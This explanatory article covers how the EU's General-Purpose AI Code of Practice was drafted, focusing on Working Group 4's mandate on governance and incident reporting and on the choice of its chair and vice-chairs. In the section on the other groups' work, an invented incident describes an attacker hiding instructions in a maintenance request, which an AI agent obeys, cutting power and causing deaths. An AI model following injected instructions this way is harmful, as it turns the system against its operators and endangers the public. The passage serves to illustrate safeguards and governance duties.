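# Working Group 4 of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: formation, mandate and choice of chairs

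## Why the EU needed a code, and how the AI Office organised the drafting

Working Group 4 was one of four groups that the European Commission's AI Office set up in 2024 to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps AI companies comply with the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The group covered how developers of the most capable models should organise their risk management internally and report serious incidents. Marietje Schaake chaired it, with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel as vice-chairs. They were among thirteen unpaid independent experts who led the four groups, wrote the drafts and finished the Code in July 2025.

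The law behind the Code is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, or AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. A provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market.

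### Two sets of duties

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. The provider must also give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless their model poses a systemic risk.

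Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Article 55 places further duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate the systemic risks, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also track, document and report serious incidents.

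The law presumes that a model belongs in the higher class if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that "a handful" of companies were developing models in that class. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the higher class, based on criteria such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can access. The threshold can change, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*.

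A provider must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, but the Act does not specify what level is adequate, which evaluations count, or who inside the company is responsible for them. Lawmakers left such details to a code of practice under Article 56.

### How the details ended up in a code

The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by application, with a ban on some uses, strict rules for other risky ones, and little or nothing for the rest. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a single model that could serve almost any application did not fit this scheme. The European Parliament responded by proposing binding requirements for "foundation models", then the usual term for roughly the same kind of model.

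By the autumn of 2023, Parliament, the Commission and national governments were negotiating the final text of the Act and had made some progress on a tiered approach, with stricter rules for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed their objection to pressure from the three countries' own AI companies and warned that it could stop the whole Act from passing. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the three governments had asked in an informal paper for codes of conduct, initially without a sanction regime. They wanted the law to focus on AI systems and their uses rather than the underlying models. According to Agence Europe, their proposal would have had developers publish a data sheet on each model, with its intended uses and the results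 of bias studies, and a European body draw up guidelines.

The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the rules, and the negotiators closed the deal in December after a session of some 36 hours. Parliament got legally binding duties on the models themselves, and the three governments got a code that would set out those duties in detail. The idea of a code may have come from the three governments' paper. This is an inference, since the negotiations left no public record, but neither Parliament nor the Council of national governments had put codes of practice for these models in its opening position. While the talks were still going on, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks corporate lobbying in Brussels, said in *Byte by byte* (2023) that large technology companies had largely kept much-needed requirements for foundation models out of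 the text.

The EU had used a code like this before. Hermanns (2025), in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*, recounts that the Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary form of self-regulation and that its signatories strengthened it in 2022. They also reported to the European Commission on how they were carrying it out, measured against agreed indicators. Article 56 similarly provides for commitments, performance indicators and regular reports. The main difference is that online platforms and other companies wrote their own commitments on disinformation, whereas the AI Office gave the drafting of the AI code to outside experts who did not represent any company.

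### The call of 30 July 2024

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 56 set a deadline for the code nine months later, on 2 May 2025. The European AI Office published its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) on 30 July, two days before the Act entered into force. The call set out who could take part and how the work would run. Applicants had until 25 August to respond, which gave them less than four weeks in the middle of the summer.

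The conditions varied by type of applicant. Model providers had to show existing operations in the EU or genuine steps towards them, such as appointing a legal representative. Companies that build on other firms' models, and industry associations, had to meet the same test and also demonstrate a legitimate interest in the Code. Civil society and rightsholder organisations needed an actual presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented a wider group. The AI Office encouraged individual publishers and authors who did not represent a wider group to work through an association. Academics and other independent experts needed no link to Europe, only proven expertise in at least one of the topics, and took part as individuals rather than for their employers. Organisations also had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, its public list of lobbying bodies. The AI Office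 did not pay participants.

Everyone whom the AI Office admitted joined the Plenary, the body that would comment on the drafts. The Plenary had four working groups, and members could choose as many as they were ready to follow:

- **Working Group 1** covered transparency and copyright, the Article 53 duties.
- **Working Group 2** covered the identification and assessment of systemic risks, including a list of the risks themselves.
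- **Working Group 3** covered technical measures to reduce those risks, cybersecurity among them.
- **Working Group 4** covered risk management and governance inside the provider, including the reporting of serious incidents.

Three of the four working groups dealt with the systemic-risk duties, which bound only a handful of companies. Lawmakers had put all of these duties together in Article 55, and the AI Office chose to divide them among three groups.

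The AI Office opened a public consultation on the same day as the call, to give the drafters material to start from. The consultation had separate parts on transparency and copyright, on systemic risk, and on how to review and monitor the Code later. Respondents could add anything else they thought relevant in a section that CAIDP's *European AI Office Launches Key Initiatives for Trustworthy General Purpose AI Models* calls "carte blanche". The original deadline was 10 September, but the AI Office accepted answers until 18 September.

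Under the plan, the chairs would write a first draft from the consultation answers and send it to the groups. The Plenary would then meet three times online, with the discussion divided by working group. Members could comment during a meeting or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs would work the comments into the next draft. Members had no vote on the text. The European AI Office asked them to look for common ground, but the chairs would decide what went into each draft, with the AI Office overseeing the process.

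In each round, the AI Office would invite model providers, who also had seats in the Plenary, to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs.

### What was to happen after delivery

The AI Office planned to present the finished Code at a closing Plenary in April 2025, where providers could say whether they expected to use it. Before the Code took effect, the AI Office and the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, would assess whether it adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result.

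The Commission could then give the Code "general validity" throughout the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of national governments. Lawmakers did not specify what general validity would mean for a company that had not signed. If the Code was not ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. Under Article 56 the Commission "may" do this, though at one point in its call the AI Office wrote "will". Providers had a reason to take part, because the alternative to a code they had helped to shape was rules written by the Commission.

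Even an approved code has limited force. Providers can use it to demonstrate compliance, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised European standard, once one exists. Providers that follow neither can show compliance by other adequate means.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, has since removed one part of this procedure, the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. Lawmakers reasoned that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval, and that a finding of adequacy is enough for providers to rely on a code. The Commission now makes that finding, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and it can still write common rules.

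### The kick-off

By 6 September 2024, almost 1,000 organisations and individuals from around the world had applied to take part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024). The Plenary met online for the first time on 30 September, and the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees. The AI Office presented first results from the consultation, which had closed less than two weeks earlier and drawn almost 430 submissions. It also confirmed April 2025 as the target for the final text, which left about seven months for three rounds of drafting.

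### The dispute over providers' access

The first provider workshop took place on 23 October. One part covered transparency and copyright, and another covered the subjects of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 together, so the companies discussed internal governance along with testing and mitigation. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the AI Office organised such workshops so that providers, as the Code's main addressees, could discuss it directly with the people drafting it. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to all Plenary members.

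Critics saw a two-class system in the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, drew on lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It counted fifteen US companies on the reported list of workshop invitees, nearly half the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Some 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. In the Plenary meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted them up or down the list. They could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled the organisers telling them that only minor changes were still possible. According to the report's unnamed sources, the promised minutes never reached the other participants.

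The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's call, which had announced an extra channel for providers from the start.

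A better defence is the wording of Article 56, under which the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". Only providers have to carry out the duties, and they also know most about how their models work. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that the other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because civil society got a place that the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access.

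The unequal access is therefore well established, and the AI Office had planned it. It is harder to show that it weakened the Code. The campaigners' two main examples are the demotion of large-scale illegal discrimination to an optional risk and the softening of the copyright measures. Both changes followed the companies' requests, but the companies were also lobbying national governments, and the US government was pressing the Commission, so the workshops may not have been decisive. Neither example comes from Working Group 4's field.

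Complaints grew as the deadline slipped. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025), Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and the policy researcher Amin Oueslati objected less to the workshops than to what came after them. They wrote that a few leading US companies had been getting bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, that went well beyond the call, which had at least promised the other participants a record of what providers said.

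The same month, Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two campaign groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman about two of the contractors who supported the drafting, the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The third contractor was the think tank CEPS. Insiders had told the campaigners that the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments before the drafters received them, which is more sensitive than administrative work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such commercial ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though he found them politically problematic.

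The AI Office nevertheless reused the design in 2025, with two working groups instead of four, for a second code on the marking and labelling of AI-generated content.

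## What Working Group 4 was asked to do

In its July 2024 call, the AI Office said Working Group 4 would identify and detail "policies and procedures to operationalise risk management in internal governance" of model providers. This means turning a general duty to manage risk into steps that particular people in a company carry out. The Office added that the task included keeping track of, documenting and reporting serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

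The AI Act contains the incident duty in almost the same words, but it has hardly any rules on internal governance for these companies. The drafters therefore had to work out for themselves what good governance requires.

### What the Act already required

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. Point (a), on model evaluation, went to Working Group 2, and point (d), on cybersecurity, went to Working Group 3. Point (c), on incidents, went to Working Group 4. It requires providers to report incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Point (b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, is broad enough that all three groups worked under it.

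Even this part left the drafters some work. "Without undue delay" could mean two days or two weeks. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is also an awkward fit, because it concerns AI systems, the finished products, and not the models inside them. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
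- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Mattias Samwald and the ten other chairs and vice-chairs asked participants whether to use this definition or write another. They also asked when a model should count as having indirectly led to an incident. For example, if a developer sells access to its model to a software firm and a hospital buys the firm's product, the developer may first hear of a death from the newspapers.

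### What the Act left open

Article 55 does not mention boards, risk officers or internal audit. Its closest provision is point (b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Recital 114 explains that providers should do this continuously, for example by adopting risk-management policies "such as accountability and governance processes" and by monitoring the model after release. Recitals are part of a law's preamble. Courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot create duties by themselves, and Recital 114 mentions governance processes only as an example.

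The Act is more explicit about high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 17 requires their providers to have a quality management system, including a framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. The Act has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models. It seems more likely that lawmakers left this to the code than that they did not want to regulate how these companies organise themselves, since Article 56 lists procedures for managing systemic risks, and their documentation, among the things a code should cover.

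That still does not settle how far the drafters could go, and companies and their lawyers soon raised the question. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024), a law firm's overview of the first draft, found obligations in it that were not in the Act. In March 2025, Elias Papadopoulos of the internet lobby group DOT Europe told Euronews (2025) that mandatory third-party risk assessment was not in the Act either. He had a point, because Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing" only "as appropriate". According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the final Code is meant to help providers meet their existing obligations without adding to them.

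The best argument for including governance anyway is that mitigation depends on it. Even excellent tests do not reduce risk if nobody who sees a bad result has the authority to act on it. On this view, a rule about who must act spells out the duty in point (b) without adding a new one. The argument works well for a rule that an executive must be responsible for a risk, but less well for a rule that an outsider must check the company's work, because a company could plausibly mitigate its risks without outside checks.

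### Governance inside an AI company

Internal governance is the set of rules for who decides what in a company and who is informed. For an AI developer, it starts with assigning responsibility for risks. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, a particular executive should be responsible for that risk and have the staff and budget to deal with it. Otherwise the safety and product teams may each assume the other is handling it.

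Somebody must also be able to stop a release. That could be the chief executive, a committee or the board, but the power means little if whoever holds it has also promised customers a launch date. The company also needs an internal auditor or an outside assessor to check the safety testing, because a team that designs the tests, runs them and reports the results has many chances to be lenient with itself.

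Finally, the board can't oversee what it doesn't hear about, so it needs regular reports, delivered before big decisions, on the risks and on whether the company follows its own rules. Employees also need a way to report problems that their managers would rather not pass on. Banks have long worked in roughly this way. The lending desk takes risks, a separate department sets limits, and internal auditors check both.

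### What the AI Office asked, and what it heard

The public consultation that opened alongside the call had four questions on internal governance, numbers 22 to 25. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, has published its completed questionnaire. In the main question, respondents rated how far they agreed that providers should take each of twenty measures. The other three covered how the rules should differ for small companies, what good practices already existed, and what would be hardest to implement.

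Some of the twenty measures concerned company structure, including independent oversight functions, whistleblower protections, and money and staff for work on risk. Others concerned releases, including staged release and "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer commits in writing to add safeguards, or to pause, as its models reach certain capabilities. The list also included customer identity checks, third-party audits, bug bounties and the logging of near-misses.

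The AI Office asked respondents for measures "in addition to serious incident reporting", but it did not ask what should count as an incident or how quickly a company should report one. Respondents could upload a document with further comments. The drafters had to ask participants about the definition in November.

The European AI Office's *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), a background note to the consultation, promised a summary based on aggregated data. CEPIC (2024), an association of picture agencies, published an account of the first results, which its director had heard at the kick-off meeting. Of 427 respondents, 32% came from industry, 25% were rightsholders, 16% came from civil society and 13% from academia. CEPIC reported broad agreement across all groups on five governance measures:

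- records of datasets, processes and decisions during development
- a risk management framework for the whole life of the model
- transparency reports, such as model cards
- mechanisms for human oversight
- internal resources for assessing and mitigating risk

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire offered two grades of agreement and only one of disagreement, and few of the respondents would ever have to follow the rules. The political scientist Robert Gorwa asked the Commission for the responses in January 2025, and according to the correspondence (Gorwa, in *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*), 22 documents came from model providers. The five measures are also the easier ones, since a company could adopt all of them without giving anyone the power to stop a release or letting an outsider check its work.

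Opinions differed more on outside checks. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reported that providers and other stakeholders disagreed over strict measures such as third-party audits. Homo Digitalis wanted a clear rule on who decides whether a risk is unacceptable, with independent assessors to support the process. It also wanted providers to publish their risk assessments, which could otherwise become "a performative check box exercise". CIPL (2024), a think tank attached to a law firm, asked for a code that was "not prescriptive", in which companies' own risk assessments would determine how the practices applied.

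*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, an expert survey from December 2024, was closer to Homo Digitalis on this point. The experts named external scrutiny as a key principle for mitigating systemic risks, along with proactive evaluation and transparency. The drafters had to consider both whether outside checks were desirable and whether the Act required them.

### International texts the drafters could use

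Article 56 requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and the call named one, the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The G7 countries started the Hiroshima Process in 2023 to deal with the risks of advanced AI and published the code that October. Its eleven points are all voluntary. One is for developers to adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management, including accountability processes. Another is for them to share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.

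The G7 code clearly influenced how the AI Office approached the subject. Under the code, companies should ensure that staff are familiar with their duties and the organisation's risk management practices. The consultation listed this as one of its twenty measures, in almost the same words. Recital 114's phrase about accountability and governance processes also appears in the G7 code, which came out shortly before negotiators agreed on the Act.

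The G7 code was less useful as a guide to what companies did. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes a voluntary reporting framework in which companies disclose how they identify and manage risks. The framework produced its first published results only in April 2025, after the drafters had written three drafts.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do this, which is close to what the AI Office asked Working Group 4 to spell out. But each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model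 had crossed one. The companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, so the Code's drafters had only a few to learn from when they began in October 2024.

The chairs and vice-chairs listed both texts among their sources in the first draft. Neither text gave them a model for the duty to report incidents, because a voluntary promise to share information does not specify what a company must tell a regulator or when.

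### Where the other groups' work began

An invented incident illustrates how the work divided between Working Group 4 and the two other groups on systemic risk.

Suppose a regional electricity company uses an AI agent to process maintenance requests. A software firm built the agent on a large model from another developer. An attacker hides instructions in a request, the agent follows them, and a district loses power overnight. Two people who depend on breathing equipment at home die.

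Under Working Group 2's rules, the developer should have identified attacks on infrastructure as a risk before release and tested how easily hidden instructions could take over the model. After the deaths, it would have to reassess the risk and find out why its tests had missed the problem.

Working Group 3 would handle the safeguards, which might include training the model to ignore such instructions, filtering them out, and limiting the tools the model can operate. The group's cybersecurity rules would matter if the attacker had broken into the developer's servers and stolen the model. Its rules would also be relevant to the technical repair after the incident.

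Working Group 4's rules would cover what people in the company do. Someone must be available at any hour to take the software firm's call, and someone must have the authority to suspend the model for every customer. The developer must record what happened and report it to the AI Office, along with the corrective measures it is considering. The responsible executive must inform the board. If an engineer had warned about this weakness months earlier, the rules should have given the engineer a way to report it and protection against retaliation. Later, someone outside the team that built the filter should check whether the company followed its own procedures.

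In practice, the division between the groups was less clear. The AI Office's consultation listed "robust security controls" among the governance measures, although cybersecurity belonged to Working Group 3. The first draft put the conditions for halting a model's development or release in the part on technical mitigation, even though the power to stop a release is central to governance. It put independent testing of models under governance, though this might be expected in Working Group 2's part. The groups therefore had to coordinate closely, and the published text does not always show which group was responsible for a given rule.

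### A title that was too broad

The group's original title referred to "general-purpose AI model providers" and did not mention systemic risk, while the titles of Working Groups 2 and 3 both ended in "for systemic risks". Read literally, Working Group 4's title covered every company with a general-purpose model, including small companies whose models are far below the threshold of 10^25 operations. But the incident duty in Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and Article 53, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models, has no rules on risk management.

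The AI Office probably did not intend the wider scope. In the same call, it said the chairs would discuss risk identification, assessment and mitigation for providers of models with systemic risk. Its consultation also placed the governance questions in the section on such models, and the main question was about measures to "effectively mitigate systemic risks". Still, a small developer that read only the title in July could reasonably have wondered whether it would soon need governance measures such as a risk committee.

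The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, renamed the group's subject "Governance risk mitigation for systemic risk" and Working Group 3's subject "Technical risk mitigation for systemic risk".

The new name limited the scope to the companies that Article 55 binds. It also presented governance as a form of mitigation. This gave governance a stronger legal basis, because Article 55 requires mitigation but governance is only an example in a recital. Recital 116, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, likewise calls for codes to focus on "specific risk assessment and mitigation measures".

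The word "internal" also disappeared from the title. That suited the chapter, which by then also covered outside experts, notifications to the AI Office and information for the public. The final Code kept the narrower scope. Its safety and security part applies only to models with systemic risk, as Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* explains.

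## How the chair and vice-chairs were chosen

The AI Office chose Working Group 4's chair and vice-chairs in the two months after its July 2024 call, from experts who had put themselves forward. They had unusual freedom in drafting the group's rules because the AI Act contains so little on governance inside AI companies.

### What the chairs did

In the call, the European AI Office said the chairs would mainly synthesise what other participants submitted, moderate their group's discussions and help to deliver good drafts efficiently. They might also set agendas, schedule meetings, attend separate workshops and report regularly on their work. Vice-chairs would help with all this.

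Most of that is ordinary committee work. The chairs' influence came from synthesising the feedback, because hundreds of comments on one draft can't all go into the next. For example, a model developer might write that a mandatory outside audit goes beyond the law, while several civil society groups write that the Code is worthless without one. A neutral summary of those comments wouldn't settle the rule, so the chairs would have to decide whether the next draft should require the audit, recommend it or drop it.

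The Code's chairs also had more freedom than people in comparable jobs. They could keep a rule that most participants disliked, whereas the committees that write Europe's technical standards have to seek consensus among their members. The Act hardly provides for such a role. Article 56 mentions independent experts only among the groups that may support the drafting.

Their freedom was limited because the AI Office supervised the work and gave legal advice, and the companies could refuse to sign the result. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without the companies' signatures would be "a joke", and so expected the companies to get enough of what they wanted to make them sign, though not everything.

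### Criteria and terms

Academics and other independent experts could apply to be chairs or vice-chairs using the same form and deadline as ordinary participants. They had to send a CV and declare any direct or indirect interests related to the Code. The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs, and its call for applications did not provide for an outside panel.

The AI Office listed three criteria. The first was expertise in the subject of at least one working group, which applicants could show through professional experience, publications, academic posts or awards. The second was the ability to do the job, for which it looked for people who had handled similar processes, for example by moderating large discussions or condensing comments from many parties. The third was independence. A chair could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and had to undertake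 to act in the public interest.

The first and third criteria conflict, especially for Working Group 4. The independence rule excluded current employees of AI companies, who know the most about how those companies manage their risks. Former employees could still qualify. Alexander Zacherl, for example, had worked at the AI company DeepMind before he became a vice-chair of Working Group 2.

The AI Office asked the chairs and vice-chairs to work unpaid every week from September 2024 to April 2025, and more intensively during the drafting rounds. The work went on until July 2025, three months longer than the applicants had agreed to. Few people can do that without a salary from elsewhere, so the terms favoured applicants from universities and think tanks whose employers would give them the time. The terms also made the chairs' employers and other funders more relevant to whether the chairs were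 independent.

The chairs also had to sign a confidentiality declaration. Until 10 July 2030, five years after the Code's publication, they may not disclose details of the drafting without the AI Office's written approval.

### The debate before the appointments

On 26 August 2024, the day after applications closed, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer called the future chairs and vice-chairs the "de facto pen holders" of the Code in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* and set out how the AI Office should pick them. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and had worked on the negotiations over the AI Act. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati and an adviser to SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

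They wanted the AI Office to select on merit, meaning strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models and practical experience of running committees at European or international level. They also thought independence would be crucial to the credibility of the process, a lesson they drew from the EU's code on disinformation, for which the Commission had pressed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair.

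Zenner and Kutterer wrote that the EU needed strong representation among the chairs because the Code should reflect EU values. But many leading experts on AI safety lived outside the EU, and a number of them had applied. Zenner and Kutterer argued that appointing well-known foreigners would make the Code more legitimate and easier for companies outside Europe to accept. This argument was as much about practicality as about quality, since most of the companies that the systemic-risk rules would bind were American.

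The appointments were expected by mid-September. By the fourth week of the month the AI Office had not announced any, although the first Plenary was only days away. Three members of Parliament (Voss of the centre-right European People's Party, the German liberal Svenja Hahn and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak) then sent the Commission a written question. According to Kroet, in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*, they asked how the Commission was selecting the chairs and how the chairs could produce an adequate code in so little time.

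Earlier in 2024, the three had together asked how the Commission would choose the head of the AI Office, and had called for an international expert with a proven track record (Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss, 2024, *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*). Because of the link between Zenner and Voss, the August article and the September question came partly from the same office, so they are weaker evidence of widespread concern than they might seem. Still, Voss, Hahn and van Sparrentak belonged to three political groups that often disagree about how strictly to regulate technology.

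On 24 September, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the appointments. This probably refers to the resignation on 16 September of Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the AI Act. Zenner and Kutterer credit Breton in particular with the idea of using a code for general-purpose models, so the process lost an important sponsor just when the AI Office had to fill its most important posts. The timing fits Bertuzzi's report but does not prove it, because the AI Office had to vet applicants from around the world in about a month and could have run late anyway.

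The Commission had not answered the question when it announced the names on 30 September. Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's work, lists a question on the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs under 5 December 2024 on its pages *Written questions of Svenja HAHN* and *Written questions of Axel VOSS*. That is more than two months after the press reported the question and three weeks after the chairs published their first draft. The reason for the gap is unclear, and neither the full text of the question nor an answer from the Commission has been found.

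Parliament had another opportunity to ask on 11 December, when it invited the AI Office, the chairs and the vice-chairs, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. By then the drafters were about to publish their second draft, and a complaint about the selection could hardly have changed it.

### Thirteen names

The Commission announced the thirteen experts on the day of the kick-off meeting. In the announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced, it said that the selection had prioritised expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance.

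The last two were not among the criteria in the July call. Adding them was consistent with the call, in which the AI Office had written only that the criteria would "include" the three it listed. Zenner and Kutterer had predicted in August that the EU's usual considerations of country and gender would play a part, but an applicant who had read only the call could not have known that nationality would count. The announcement also left out the second original criterion, the ability to do the job. It reappeared in March 2025 as "experience" in the European AI Office's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which listed all the considerations together.

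The thirteen were five women and eight men. The best known was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award, who chaired Working Group 3. The Commission presented ten of the thirteen as nationals of EU countries, but eight had stated affiliations outside the Union, at universities in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom or, in one case, at an American think tank. Zenner and Kutterer thus got much of what they had wanted, though often in the same person. An expert with an EU passport and a post at Stanford counted towards European representation and also brought a connection to the place where companies were building the technology.

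All three leaders of Working Group 4 were EU nationals, from the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany, but the Commission listed no current post in the EU for any of them. The group was also the only one led mostly by women.

In its call, the AI Office planned to give one chair a central role in coordinating the groups and consolidating their drafts. Zenner and Kutterer had imagined this chair as a ninth person alongside eight others. The AI Office appointed more people than they expected but never designated a coordinator. The lack of a coordinator may not have mattered much for Working Group 4, because the three groups on systemic risk eventually wrote a single chapter together.

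The AI Office had said only that it "might" publish the declarations of interests and CVs of those it appointed. The biographies in the announcement were a few sentences each and did not cover financial interests, and it is unclear whether the declarations ever became public. The third draft stated that the selection had taken account of the "absence of financial interests". Without the declarations, readers had to rely on the AI Office's assurance.

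Alexander Peukert, the law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, went further on his own initiative and put a record of his contacts online. The Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives the date and place of each meeting, whom he met and what they discussed. The list is useful because the chairs were free to meet privately with anyone who asked, in addition to holding the official workshops. It shows who had a chance to influence a chair, but not whether the chair had something to gain, which a declaration of interests would show.

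### Marietje Schaake

Marietje Schaake, the chair of Working Group 4, was a member of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019, where she worked on trade, foreign affairs and technology policy. When she was appointed, she was a fellow at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center and its Institute for Human-Centered AI, and wrote a column for the *Financial Times*. She was also a member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI and sat on the boards of several non-profit organisations.

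Schaake's background fits the AI Office's second criterion better than its first. She had spent ten years in the European Parliament, where almost nothing passes without a deal between parties and countries, and this was good preparation for running a group whose members wanted opposite things. She also came close to the profile that Zenner and Kutterer had described, someone with committee experience at European or international level. She had left Parliament before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so she had no vote on it.

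Her book *The Tech Coup*, published in September 2024, the month of her appointment, argues that technology companies have taken over functions and powers that used to belong to governments, without the accountability of democratic governments, and that lawmakers should take them back. This made her an interesting choice to oversee a voluntary code, in which companies would promise to govern themselves. A sympathetic reader could expect her to insist on commitments that outsiders can check, though a company might reasonably have worried that she had already made up her mind.

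### Markus Anderljung

Markus Anderljung, from Sweden, had worked most directly on the group's subject. He studied AI regulation, responsible development of the most advanced models, and compute governance, which means using access to computing power to oversee AI. He had been deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in the United Kingdom. He had also been seconded to the British Cabinet Office and worked as a senior consultant at the Swedish arm of the accounting firm EY. He belonged to an OECD expert group on the future of AI.

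In September 2024, the Commission described him as an adjunct fellow of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and mentioned GovAI only in a list of earlier roles. An adjunct fellowship is usually a side appointment, so readers could not tell from the announcement who his main employer was. The AI Office should have made that clear, because the post was unpaid and had an independence requirement.

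In 2023 Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on models capable enough to threaten public safety. He and his co-authors called industry self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to intervene as well. They proposed three building blocks:

- a process for setting standards for developers
- registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what developers are doing
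- mechanisms to ensure that developers comply, which might include enforcement powers for a regulator or a licence requirement

They also suggested initial safety standards, under which developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and respond to what they learn afterwards.

Working Group 4's remit overlaps with much of the paper. Using risk assessments in release decisions is a matter of internal governance, and reporting to a regulator was the only part of the remit that the Act already required. Anderljung had therefore worked out a position on several of the group's questions before taking the job, including the disputed one about outside scrutiny. The Code could not go as far as the paper, because a voluntary document can't create a licence requirement.

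### Anka Reuel

Anka Reuel, from Germany, was a doctoral candidate in computer science at Stanford, where she worked in one laboratory on trustworthy AI and another on intelligent systems. She was also a fellow in geopolitics and technology at Harvard's Belfer Center. Her field was technical AI governance, which she and her co-authors defined in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI.

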